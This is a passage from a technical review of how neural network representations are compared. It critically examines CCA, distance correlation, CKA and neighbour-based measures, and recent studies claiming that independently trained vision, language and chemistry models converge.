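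For the spiral, the ideal value is (1 + 1 − 1)/1 = 1, and the measured value was 0.98. The method estimates each dimension by comparing every point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to its second nearest. In high dimensions these two distances tend to be almost equal.

The low dCor of 0.02 is consistent with the theorem that dCor is zero only for independent variables. With 5,000 points, the ordinary dCor of two unrelated variables would be about 0.025, but Basile and colleagues report 0.00 for unrelated data, so their values are probably squared or corrected for bias. On the squared scale, 0.02 corresponds to a dCor of about 0.14 and is far above chance. A shuffle test would therefore detect the relation, even though dCor understates its strength.

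In a second experiment, each data set had four variables, and the variables in the second were sines and cosines of those in the first or of their combinations. The results depended heavily on how the original variables were distributed:

| Distribution of the original variables | CCA | dCor | Intrinsic dimension correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with standard deviation π | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
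| Uniform between −π and π | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.92 |

The sine relation accounts for most of the rise in the CCA score. The correlation between x and sin x is 0.78 when x is uniform between −π and π, but only 0.03 when x is normal with standard deviation π, because more values fall in later waves of the sine. Averaging 0.78 with zeros for the other three relations gives 0.20, close to the measured 0.23. How nonlinear a relation looks therefore depends on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the function.

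Basile and colleagues also varied nonlinearity directly in an untrained network with 15 layers of 784 units. Its activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by an adjustable slope. A slope of 1 makes the network linear, and a slope of 0 gives ReLU. The researchers compared images of handwritten digits with the network's final representations of them. As the slope fell towards 0, SVCCA, dCor, linear CKA and Gaussian CKA dropped below 0.5, while intrinsic dimension correlation stayed above 0.75.

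This is good evidence that the new measure is less sensitive to nonlinear distortion. It also shows the limit of such measures. The network had learned nothing, so a score above 0.75 here means that its random weights preserved much of the information in the images.

### Images and text

The same study compared five image models with five text models on photographs paired with text. On a collection of news articles, the established measures averaged between 0.25 and 0.29 over all pairs of models and were high only for pairs with the same type of input. Intrinsic dimension correlation averaged 0.66 and was also substantial between image and text models. Two other collections of captioned photographs gave similar results. Basile and colleagues conclude that the representations have highly nonlinear correlations.

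The scores could also be low because the image and text models match linearly in only some directions. The models might share a few directions but differ in the rest, which would lower the SVCCA average, or share only weak directions, which would lower dCor and CKA. Yoon and colleagues found first canonical correlations of about 0.9 between image and language models, compared with 0.5 for mismatched inputs, which is some evidence of a strong linear match. Basile and colleagues themselves cite research in which a linear map was usually enough to carry information between image and text models for tasks such as classification. Comparing linear and nonlinear prediction on held-out pairs would help decide between the two explanations.

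The new scores are also hard to interpret as absolute values. When Basile and colleagues freely shuffled the representations of nine image models, which removed any relation between them, intrinsic dimension correlation still averaged 0.17 and reached 0.39 for one model. The scores also depend on how dimension is estimated. With a different estimator, the score for the normal variables in the table above fell from 0.67 to 0.38. The shuffle tests by Basile and colleagues do support the weaker claim that paired images and texts have dependent representations.

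### Why dCor is almost linear in wide layers

dCor can lose most of its ability to detect nonlinear relations in wide layers. *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proves this for data with many more dimensions than inputs, if the units within each layer are not too strongly correlated.

Distances in high dimensions are nearly equal. Suppose a layer has 768 independent normal units with variance 1. The squared distance between two inputs averages 1,536 and typically varies by about 78, or 5%. Over this narrow range, the square root is almost a straight line. For example, the square root of 1.05 is 1.0247, and the straight-line approximation gives 1.025. Using distances is therefore almost the same as using squared distances, which would turn squared dCor into linear CKA.

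Zhu and colleagues reach the same result through covariances. They show that the bias-corrected squared distance covariance is approximately

(1/τ) Σᵢⱼ cov²(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where the sum covers every pair of units, one from each model, and τ depends on the variances. Covariance measures only linear relations. If every unit in one model is uncorrelated with every unit in the other, the sum is close to zero however strongly the units depend on each other, and a test based on dCor detects the relation no more often than it raises a false alarm. CKA with a Gaussian kernel has the same weakness when the kernel's width is the median distance.

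Whether dCor can detect a nonlinear relation depends as much on the number of inputs as on the number of units. Suppose X has 768 independent normal units and Y contains their squares, so X determines Y completely. By a rough calculation, the population value of squared dCor is only about 1/768, or 0.0013. With 1,024 inputs, chance alone typically changes the corrected score by about that much, so the relation would be hard to detect. With 10,000 inputs, the chance variation falls to about 0.00014 and the relation would be clear. This agrees with *Asymptotic Distributions of High-Dimensional Distance Correlation Inference* (2019), which shows that a rescaled dCor can detect some purely nonlinear relations when the dimension is only moderately high.

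Real layers often have far fewer effective dimensions than units, which weakens the effect. With 20 effective dimensions, the squared distances vary by about 32%, and the squared dCor in this example would be about 0.05. This value is easy to detect with a few thousand inputs, but it is still very low given that one model determines the other.

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues compute the distance covariance for each pair of units and add up the results. In their simulations, this detected nonlinear relations that the ordinary version missed. For two layers of 768 units, it requires 589,824 comparisons. It also misses relations that involve several units at once. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, their product is independent of each one alone, although the two together determine it. Because the method compares individual units, rotating a representation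 can also change the result, which is a serious drawback when the choice of units is partly arbitrary.

### What a distortion-proof score leaves out

A measure that is unaffected by any nonlinear distortion is also unaffected by how a representation arranges its inputs. Basile and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their measure less informative about geometry, since the score is high whatever transformation relates the two representations.

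This is a large loss for neural networks, because their layers mostly rearrange their inputs. An unrestricted nonlinear measure has the same flaw as mutual information. If no layer discards information, the measure gives a score of 1 between the pixels and any layer, even though a linear classifier that easily separates cats from dogs in the last hidden layer usually does badly on the pixels. The next layer of a network also starts by computing weighted sums of its inputs, so it matters whether a feature is available linearly or only after several more steps of computation.

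## What have comparisons of independently trained models found?

Many recent comparisons test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that neural networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we perceive are shadows of a more basic reality. Under the hypothesis, photographs and captions are like these shadows, and capable models converge on a statistical model of the world behind them. The main evidence was that stronger language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

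But stronger models also tend to be wider and deeper, which can raise similarity scores by chance.

### Does similarity grow with capability?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeats the comparison with calibrated scores. Gröger and colleagues compared 12 language models from three families with 17 vision models from five, for a total of 204 pairs. The inputs were 1,024 Wikipedia images and their accompanying texts. For each pair of models, the researchers kept the highest score across all pairs of layers, then repeated the search on shuffled rows to find the chance level. The representations had between 192 and 8,192 dimensions, so the widest had eight dimensions per input.

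One of their measures was mKNN, the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common.

The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability across pairs. The slower measures cover only 48 pairs, all with DINOv2 vision models.

| Measure | Pairs | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
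| Linear CKA, DINOv2 only | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| CKA with a built-in bias correction | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues report that SVCCA also lost its trend on the 48 pairs. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on a global geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

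The evidence that mKNN rises with capability is good, because calibration hardly changes the trend. The evidence about global geometry is less clear. The two versions of CKA should agree after calibration, but they give correlations of 0.45 and −0.01. The 204 pairs also include only 12 language models, too few to distinguish a moderate trend from none.

The similarity remained even where the trend disappeared, with all 204 pairs scoring significantly above chance on both mKNN and CKA. The representations in every pair are therefore statistically dependent, as we would expect if both encode the subject of the image. The mKNN trend supports a weak form of shared geometry, in which models increasingly place the same inputs close together but may differ in how close they place them.

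### Which inputs are close, or how far apart they are?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing mKNN with CKA changes two things at once, because mKNN is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on it. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that, like mKNN, ignores the size of distances.

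The measure compares the two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. To build one, we go through all pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and link a pair only if no chain of links connects it yet. For n inputs, each tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these links that appear in both trees.

In this invented example, three models each place four inputs on a line:

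| Model | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Links in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 | cat–dog, car–truck, dog–car |
| B | 0 | 2 | 30 | 31 | cat–dog, car–truck, dog–car |
| C | 1 | 0 | 7 | 5 | cat–dog, car–truck, cat–truck |

With one neighbour per input, mKNN is 1 for every pair of models. The trees of A and B also match completely, although the gap between dog and car is 4 in one model and 28 in the other. The trees of A and C share only two of their three links because they connect the animals to the vehicles differently.

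On the same 204 pairs, the calibrated tree score generally rose with capability, as mKNN did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

The tree is less global than this suggests. Unless distances are tied, it contains the link between each input and its nearest neighbour. Two inputs can share such a link, so 1,024 inputs produce at least 512 of them, about half of the tree's 1,023 links. Two models that match only in their nearest neighbours could therefore get a high tree score, and the correlation of 0.968 may partly reflect this overlap. Scoring only the links that join larger groups, such as dog–car in the example, would be a better test of global agreement.

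To test agreement about distances, You and colleagues kept the shared neighbours and links but gave each one a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ)

Here d_X and d_Y are the distances between the two inputs in each model, divided by the 90th percentile of that model's distances. With a smaller τ, the two distances must agree more closely. The last two columns below show how much of the original score remained.

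| τ | Weight if the distances differ by 20% | mKNN remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Almost 0 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Any mismatch lowers the score as τ shrinks, so the drop by itself is not evidence of disagreement. You et al. rely instead on how the score changes with model capability. This trend flattened as τ fell, for both mKNN and the tree. They found the same pattern with another definition of distance and in 143 pairs of video and text models.

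The percentages in the table are consistent with a typical mismatch of roughly 20% in distance. Whether this is large depends on how much the distances vary. In wide layers, most distances are nearly equal, so even two unrelated models could have distances within 20% of each other. At the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, only distances that agree to about one part in ten thousand receive much weight, so scores there depend largely on chance. The results support the claim that agreement about neighbours grows more clearly than agreement about distances, but they don't show that the distances are unrelated.

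### When ignorance raises distance correlation

Edamadaka and colleagues found that two models can also look more alike because both represent their inputs badly. They studied 59 models, including general language models and models of atomic structures, proteins, and text descriptions of molecules. They compared the models' last hidden layers on 50,000 structures sampled from each of several collections. They measured similarity with dCor and with CKNNA, a version of CKA restricted to pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models.

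On familiar materials, models that predicted energies more accurately were more similar to the best model, UMA Medium. Shared training data could explain part of this apparent convergence. UMA was trained on OMat24, which also supplied the test materials, so other models trained on OMat24 should both predict these energies well and resemble UMA. Models with the same training data were also more alike than models with the same architecture. However, the link between accuracy and similarity also appeared within single model families, which is some evidence that data is not the whole explanation.

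They then gave the materials models larger, unfamiliar molecules from a collection called OMol25. The models predicted energies less accurately, but dCor between them rose. A third measure, information imbalance, also showed more agreement. It is based on how each input's nearest neighbour in one model ranks among that input's neighbours in the other. The score is close to 0 if the rank is always near the top and close to 1 if it is random. On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all pairs of models scored close to 0, whichever model the nearest neighbours came from. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models collapse onto a similar representation that omits important chemical information.

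CKNNA decreased on the same molecules. CKNNA and information imbalance can disagree because CKNNA used only each input's 25 nearest neighbours among 50,000 inputs. If an input's nearest neighbour in one model is 500th in the other, information imbalance is only 0.02, but that neighbour does not count towards CKNNA.

An invented example shows how losing information can raise dCor. Suppose that on familiar inputs, each model has ten equally strong directions and shares five with the other. dCor is then about 0.7. Now suppose that on unfamiliar inputs, both models represent little except the size of the molecule, so one shared direction holds 99% of the variance and the other nine are weak and unrelated. dCor rises almost to 1, while the mean canonical correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.1 because the models now share one direction instead of five.

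A high dCor therefore cannot show whether two models share a rich representation or the same crude one. This ambiguity also affects the study's result on small molecules from the QM9 dataset, where more accurate models had a higher dCor with the best model. The researchers chose dCor there because they considered these molecules unfamiliar too, and dCor is hardest to interpret on unfamiliar molecules. The trend with accuracy is still evidence against a complete collapse, which would make the inaccurate models look alike as well. One model family, MACE-OFF, was accurate on these molecules but only weakly similar to the other accurate models, so good performance doesn't require the common representation.

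The study also found that models needed similar numbers of variables to describe the same collection, about 5 for QM9 and 10 for OMat24. This is weak evidence of convergence, because two models can each need ten variables without using the same ones.

### Do language models share a subspace for concepts?

In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) used CCA to compare five language models from the GPT-2, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. They wrote 324 short texts about 18 reasoning concepts, such as modular arithmetic and causal chains, with three examples per concept. Each example appeared in six forms: English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps.

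For each model, they averaged the activations for each concept over all forms and examples, then kept the ten principal components that best separated the 18 averages. They projected all 324 texts onto these components and ran CCA between models. The mean canonical correlation was 0.92 for the two Qwen models and between 0.79 and 0.90 for pairs of models from different families.

Yuan and Su report no shuffled baseline for these correlations, but we can estimate the chance level. It depends on how many of the 324 rows are really independent:

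| Case | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|
| Reported, different model families | 0.79–0.90 |
| Unrelated models, 324 independent rows | About 0.15 |
| Unrelated models that represent all 18 texts on a concept identically | About 0.70 |

In the last case, each model has only 18 distinct rows, so at least three of the ten correlations must equal 1 and the rest are also high by chance. The real models are between the two extremes. A classifier trained on these ten directions with texts in one form identified the concept of texts in another form 53% to 72% of the time, so texts on the same concept were similar but not identical. Shuffling whole concepts would give the right baseline.

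The directions in all five models were also chosen using the same concept labels, so some of the agreement comes from the selection itself. The scores may well reflect a shared subspace for these concepts, but it is uncertain how far they exceed chance. Yuan and Su call the structure universal, but ten selected directions in models with 1,600 to 4,096 dimensions don't justify that claim.

### One space for five frozen models

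If two models share a geometry, we should be able to align them by rotation alone. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five frozen language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Four were transformers from different organisations. The fifth, Mamba, is a state-space model, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state instead of accessing earlier tokens individually.

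They wrote two sets of 200 short texts and averaged each model's activations over the tokens of each text. Their method has three steps:

1. Reduce each model's representation to 100 principal components.
2. Rotate each model onto the average of all five, allowing reflections but no stretching.
3. Recompute the average and repeat until it stops changing.

They fitted the components and rotations on 128 texts and tested them on 32 others. For each test text, they took its position according to one model and checked whether the nearest position according to another model belonged to the same text. In the final layer, it did 91% of the time on the first set and 93% on the second, compared with 3% by chance. The texts came from eight categories, so choosing at random within the correct category would succeed about a quarter of the time. Linear maps fitted separately to each pair of models succeeded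 82% and 85% of the time.

Before any fitting, the models also had the same nearest neighbour for a text 32% and 41% of the time, compared with 0.6% by chance. Pairs that included Mamba agreed less often than pairs of transformers, but even the weakest pair agreed at least 35 times as often as expected by chance.

The match is good evidence for a partly shared geometry because it holds on new texts and replicates on a second set, but it doesn't show how much of that geometry comes from training. Retrieval was 99% accurate at the input layer, where the models mostly agree because they receive the same words. Gabriel and colleagues ruled out text length and word rarity as explanations for the final layer's agreement, but the words themselves could still contribute. Testing untrained models of the same designs would show how much they contribute.

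The shared space worked less well for some types of text. When it was fitted on ordinary prose, retrieval among ten texts of the same type was 90% accurate for commands and lists but 30% accurate for mathematical expressions, compared with 10% by chance. Adding computer code and foreign-language texts to the fitting data raised accuracy on those types from 45% to 84%. A low score for one type of content may therefore mean only that the fitting data didn't include it.

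Two promising results failed when the researchers added controls. The first came from comparing categories of text instead of individual texts. The distances between categories had an average correlation of 0.91 across models, but code and foreign-language text inflated it because every model places both far from everything else. Without them the correlation was 0.81, and random groupings of the same texts gave 0.63, so the result was barely significant.

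The second signal was that a question's position in the shared space seemed to predict whether Pythia, one of the models, would answer it correctly. The separation of arithmetic questions from factual ones could explain this, because Pythia got all 24 arithmetic questions wrong and 21 of 24 factual questions right. Across all questions, the nearest neighbour had the same outcome 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among factual questions alone, the rate was 83% against a baseline of 77%. That difference is not significant, but with only three wrong answers, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

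### High similarity in the middle layers

In the middle layers, the rotations of Gabriel and colleagues matched only 26% to 40% of texts. Radwan (2026), in *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*, found much more agreement in the middle layers of six larger language models from five families. Radwan gave the models 5,000 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over tokens, kept 200 principal components and compared the models with a calibrated score based on linear CKA. The median score was 0.907 and the lowest was 0.834. On sentences from Wikipedia, the median score a quarter of the way through the network was also 0.907.

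As a control, Radwan compared trained models with untrained ones and found a median of 0.041. This shows that training changes the representations. Showing that training makes models more alike would require comparing untrained models with one another.

The two studies used different models, but their different measures may also explain the contrast. Models must agree on many details to match individual sentences. Linear CKA can be high when they agree on one strong direction, and Radwan reports that a single direction dominates the agreement between these language models. The score of 0.907 is therefore evidence that the models' strongest variation matches, but not that they share a 200-dimensional subspace. CCA would be practical for testing whether they do with 5,000 sentences and 200 components, since the mean squared canonical correlation for unrelated models would be only 0.04.

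Sentence length could produce such a direction. In three of the transformers that Gabriel and colleagues studied, the first token always had the largest activation vector. Suppose this vector has length 1,000 and hardly changes between sentences, while the other tokens' vectors have lengths of about 10. The average over a ten-token sentence then has a component of about 100 in the first token's direction, and the average over a twenty-token sentence has a component of about 50. The strongest variation in the averages would come from sentence length, so any two models with this property would get a high linear CKA. This is only a possible explanation for Radwan's result, and leaving out the first token before averaging would test it.

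### Models that never read the same text

Most large language models train on much of the same web text, which could explain why they look alike. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this overlap by comparing models that each learned a single language. Its nine main models had the same design but separate training texts and vocabularies. At most 0.1% of the non-English training text was English. The study compared the models across all 36 language pairs, using translations of the same sentences as inputs.

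| How each row is built | Linear CKA in the last layer, matched translations | Shuffled translations |
|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens, with later tokens weighted more | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Plain average over tokens | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Individual words matched across languages | 0.38 | 0.03 |

Related languages scored higher, at 0.82 for English and German compared with 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Similarity also rose with each increase in training text, from 5 to 1,000 megabytes per model, although the models trained on more text were larger too.

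Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface features of the text cannot explain the gap between matched and shuffled sentences. But long sentences usually have long translations, and names and numbers carry over, so shuffling removes these similarities along with the shared meaning. The word-level comparison is less affected by sentence length, and its score of 0.38 is still well above 0.03. It is better evidence that the models arrange meanings in partly similar ways, though it also suggests that the sentence-level scores overstate the agreement.

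The study shows that models can become similar without being trained on the same text. The texts still describe the same world and come from related cultures and topics, so they share the kind of common source proposed in the Platonic hypothesis.

### Do the directions that CCA selects carry useful information?

If independently trained models share their important directions, a classifier that uses only those directions should lose little accuracy. Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos (2026), in *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis*, tested this on frozen vision transformers of four sizes. They fitted CCA between two models on a tenth of ImageNet's training images, projected each model's representations onto its canonical directions and trained a linear classifier on the projections.

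They report that CCA improves accuracy even when it removes no dimensions. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 44.7–44.8% when paired with any of three larger models. They interpret this as a transfer of knowledge from the larger model.

Their formula suggests another explanation. When the number of dimensions stays the same, the projection first rescales the representation so that every direction has equal variance (whitening), then rotates it. The partner affects only the rotation. Both steps are invertible, so they add no information that was unavailable to a linear classifier. Whitening can still raise accuracy because gradient descent learns slowly along directions with little variance. Whitening would also explain why all three partners gave nearly the same result.

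The cases where CCA does remove dimensions are more informative. For these, the table compares CCA with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps each model's highest-variance directions.

| Model and dimensions kept | Original accuracy | All dimensions after CCA | Fewer dimensions with CCA | Fewer dimensions with PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 192 of 384 | 63.3% | 68.4% | 65.9% | 61.9% |
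| Base, 384 of 768 | 68.6% | 74.7% | 73.1% | 68.4% |
| Base, 192 of 768 | 68.6% | 74.7% | 69.9% | 65.8% |
| Large, 768 of 1,024 | 79.6% | 81.2% | 80.9% | 79.8% |
| Large, 384 of 1,024 | 79.6% | 81.2% | 79.3% | 79.4% |
| Large, 192 of 1,024 | 79.6% | 81.2% | 76.3% | 78.1% |

Removing dimensions always gave lower accuracy than keeping them all after CCA. The directions a model shared with its partner were still useful. For the base model, keeping half of them gave 73.1% accuracy, close to the 74.7% from keeping them all. But PCA did better than CCA when the large model was reduced the most, and where CCA did better, whitening may explain some or all of its advantage. Whitening the PCA components too would separate the effect of whitening from the effect of which directions were kept.

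Whitening can also lower accuracy. On Caltech-101, a smaller collection of photographs, CCA reduced one model's accuracy from 86.3% to 55.2%. Lewis and colleagues attribute the drop to the dataset's very unequal class sizes.

The results are consistent with a shared subspace that contains much of the information about image classes. They don't show that agreement between models identifies useful directions better than variance does. Also, the ImageNet models in the table were all trained on the same labels.

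### Where the findings conflict

Radwan's high scores within vision and within language are compatible with the results of Gröger and colleagues, although Radwan presents the scores as a rebuttal. Gröger and colleagues found significant global similarity in every pair, but little evidence that global similarity between images and text grows with capability. Radwan's high scores don't test this, because they come from pairs of models with the same type of input.

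Two results on the similarity between vision and language models also appear to conflict but are consistent. Gröger and colleagues found all their pairs significant, while Radwan reports a median calibrated CKA of 0.04 between four vision models and six language models and describes it as chance. The calibrated score is set to zero unless the original score exceeds the 5% threshold. A median of 0.04 therefore means that at least half of Radwan's pairs exceeded it, so the similarity is very weak but not absent.

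A more serious disagreement concerns the number of inputs. Radwan reports that Koepke and colleagues (2026) argue that the measured convergence is an artefact of small samples and disappears as inputs are added. Radwan found that calibrated CKA stayed almost constant from 1,000 inputs upwards. That answers the objection for CKA between models of the same type, but the best evidence for convergence between images and text comes from mKNN with 1,024 inputs. An image's ten nearest neighbours among so few may just show the same subject, whereas among a million images they could differ only in details, and two models might no longer agree on which are nearest. Repeating the mKNN comparison with many more inputs would show whether the agreement is limited to broad subjects.

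Results are also mixed on whether similarity rises with capability. Similarity rose with the amount of training text in the monolingual models and with accuracy in the materials models. But when Radwan trained an image classifier from scratch, its similarity to a fixed reference built from other trained models rose from 0.14 to 0.58 in the first 5 of 50 passes through the data and then levelled off, while accuracy continued to rise from 46% to 76%. Radwan measured similarity with linear CKA, which can level off once the strongest directions match. The classifier might still have been becoming more similar to the other models in its weaker directions or in which inputs it placed near each other. Tracking mKNN during the same training run would distinguish these possibilities.

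## Does a high correlation mean that two models work in the same way?

Two models can have highly correlated activations and still use them differently, because neither CCA nor distance correlation measures what later layers do with those activations. In certain models, though, if two networks behave identically, the activations in their last hidden layers must be linearly related.

### When equal outputs force a linear match

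Many classifiers and language models end in the same way. The last hidden layer represents an input x as a vector f(x) of M numbers. Each possible output y, such as a class or the next token, has its own vector g(y) of the same length. The dot product of the two vectors is the output's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)), summed over all outputs y′

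Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models match in the probability they give to every output for every input, an invertible linear map connects their representations. They call this property linear identifiability.

The proof compares the probabilities of two outputs, A and B. The denominator cancels from their ratio, and taking the logarithm leaves

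log p(A | x) − log p(B | x) = (g(A) − g(B))ᵀ f(x)

The left side is the same in both models, so the right side must be too. M such pairs of outputs give M linear equations for f(x). The same pairs give M equations for the other model's representation f′(x), using that model's output vectors. If L and L′ are the matrices whose columns are the two models' difference vectors, then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). When L and L′ are invertible, f(x) equals a fixed matrix times f′(x) for every input x.

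Suppose M is 2 and there are three outputs. For some input, the log-ratios of the second and third outputs to the first are 1 and 2. If one model's difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its representation of that input must be (1, 2). If the other model's difference vectors are (1, 1) and (0, 1), its representation must be (−1, 2). In general, for log-ratios a and b, the two representations are (a, b) and (a − b, b). Each is a sheared copy of the other, so both canonical correlations are 1. Equal outputs therefore guarantee that the models share a subspace, but the distances between inputs can still differ, as they do here.

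The proof requires M linearly independent difference vectors, and therefore at least M + 1 outputs. Language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 usually meet this condition because their vocabularies are much larger than their layer widths. A classifier with ten classes and 512 units in its last hidden layer does not meet it. Its probabilities fix at most nine directions in that layer and leave the rest free. This fits the earlier finding by Kornblith and colleagues that CIFAR-10 networks share a subspace of only about ten dimensions in their last hidden layer.

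The theorem also covers only the last representation before the output. The layers that compute f can have any depth or design, so two models could compute the same f in different ways. A high canonical correlation in the last layer may follow from similar outputs alone, and if so, it adds no evidence about how the models produce those outputs.

### When the outputs are only close

Separately trained models almost never have exactly equal outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, asked how close the outputs must be for the representations to match approximately. They shift each model's logits to average zero for every input, then define the squared logit distance d² as the average squared length of the difference between the two models' logit vectors. For two models with representations of the same width M, they prove that

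mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ)

Here μ is the smallest variance of the first model's logits along any of the M directions in which they vary. If the logits vary equally in all M directions, Mμ is their total variance, and the mean canonical correlation is at least 1 − d² / (Mμ).

One low-variance direction makes the guarantee much weaker. Suppose M is 2 and the logits have variances of 100 and 1 in their two directions. A second model reproduces the first direction but replaces the second with tiny, unrelated variation. The squared logit distance is about 1, out of a total variance of 101, but the canonical correlations are 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, the lowest value the bound allows.

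The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a more common way to compare outputs. It averages the difference between two models' log-probabilities, weighting each output by its probability in the first model, so very unlikely outputs have little effect. For example, suppose one model gives an output a probability of 0.001, another gives it 0.000001, and both give the remainder to a single alternative. The KL divergence is about 0.006, but the squared logit distance is about 24. In earlier work, Nielsen and other colleagues constructed models with an arbitrarily small KL divergence but a low mean canonical correlation.

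A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if neither model ever gives any output a probability below some number τ, with τ less than 1/3:

d² ≤ (4 log(τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

This bound is of little use for language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/100,000, so a KL divergence of 0.001 guarantees only that d² is below about 53,000. The bound cannot be improved much, because Nielsen and colleagues give an example that nearly reaches it, apart from the logarithm.

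Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, which is closely related to the KL divergence, so these results do not explain why separately trained networks often match linearly. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that other factors, such as what happens early in training, may be the cause.

### The same answers from different representations

Nielsen and colleagues then tested the theory on knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher and others the squared logit distance. Each task had five teachers, and each teacher had five students of each kind.

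| Task | Width of representation | Students trained on | Label accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points in 7 classes | 2 | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| | | Logit distance | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 50 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| | | Logit distance | 49.3% | 0.76 |
| Bird images in 33 classes | 10 | KL divergence | 93% | 0.42 |
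| | | Logit distance | 92% | 0.99 |

Within each task, the two kinds of student were about equally accurate, but the KL students' representations were much less similar to the teacher's. The bird images had labelled attributes, such as the colour of the crest. A linear classifier identified the attribute correctly 92% of the time from the teacher's representation, 72% from the logit students' and 6% from the KL students', compared with about 3% for guessing. A tool for reading attributes from the teacher's representation would therefore have been almost useless on a KL student that classified birds just as well.

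However, equal accuracy is a loose standard of equal behaviour. The KL students could still rank the unlikely classes differently from the teacher, while the logit students had to match that ranking. The experiments are also small, and Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested language models.

### A correlation of 1 between models that disagree

Conversely, two models can have similar representations and behave differently, even when the representations come from the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues construct two models with two-dimensional representations and five outputs. In the first, the representations of the inputs form clusters, and each cluster points in the same direction as the vector of the output that the model assigns to it. The second is a copy of the first with every representation f(x) rotated 45° anticlockwise and every output vector g(y) rotated 45° clockwise.

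Rotation does not change canonical correlations, so their mean is 1 for both the representations and the output vectors. Distance correlation between the representations is also 1, because rotation preserves distances. But the inputs have moved 90° relative to the outputs, so inputs that the first model assigns to output 1 go to output 2 in the second, and those it assigns to output 2 go to output 3. Detecting this disagreement requires checking that the same linear map aligns the representations and, in its inverse form, the output vectors.

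Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show in *Not All Solutions Are Created Equal* that deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers, can have similar functions without similar representations, and vice versa. As an example, suppose the models from earlier sections each have two hidden units and one output, and their inputs are three independent quantities s, u and v, each with variance 1.

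| Hidden units of first network | Hidden units of second network | Outputs | Mean canonical correlation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, 10u | 10v, s | s and s | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| s, 10u | s, 10u | s and u | 1 | 1 |

The networks in the first row compute the same function, although almost all the variation in their hidden layers is unrelated. The large hidden unit in each network has an outgoing weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the output. In the second row, the hidden layers are identical, but the outputs are unrelated because they depend on different hidden units.

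Braun and colleagues also found that this freedom shrinks if a network must still work when its weights contain random errors. In the first row, an error of 0.1 in the outgoing weight of 10u would add u to the output, which is as large as s. Such errors would affect a network without that unused direction less. If training favours this robustness, trained networks may resemble each other more than their function alone requires.

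### Small directions that matter

A similarity score can also miss a change that ruins a network's behaviour. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt compared similarity measures in 2021 and argued that a good one should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore those that don't. One change they tried was deleting principal components from a representation. They favoured the Procrustes distance, but every measure they tested had weaknesses, and in some settings all of them failed.

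Similarity scores can stay high even after most of a layer's components are deleted. Suppose a layer has 100 principal components, and the kth has 1/k times the variance of the first. If we keep only the first three, linear CKA between the original layer and the reduced one is still 0.91. The mean canonical correlation is 1, because it averages over only the three remaining directions. Yet any later layer that relied on the fourth component would no longer receive it.

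*ReSi*, the benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues, also tests similarity measures against behaviour. Its results for BERT models showed that even the better measures are only loosely related to agreement in predictions. Another test uses groups of networks trained on data with different shortcuts, which are easy clues to the right label, and checks whether a measure gives higher similarity scores to networks trained with the same shortcut.

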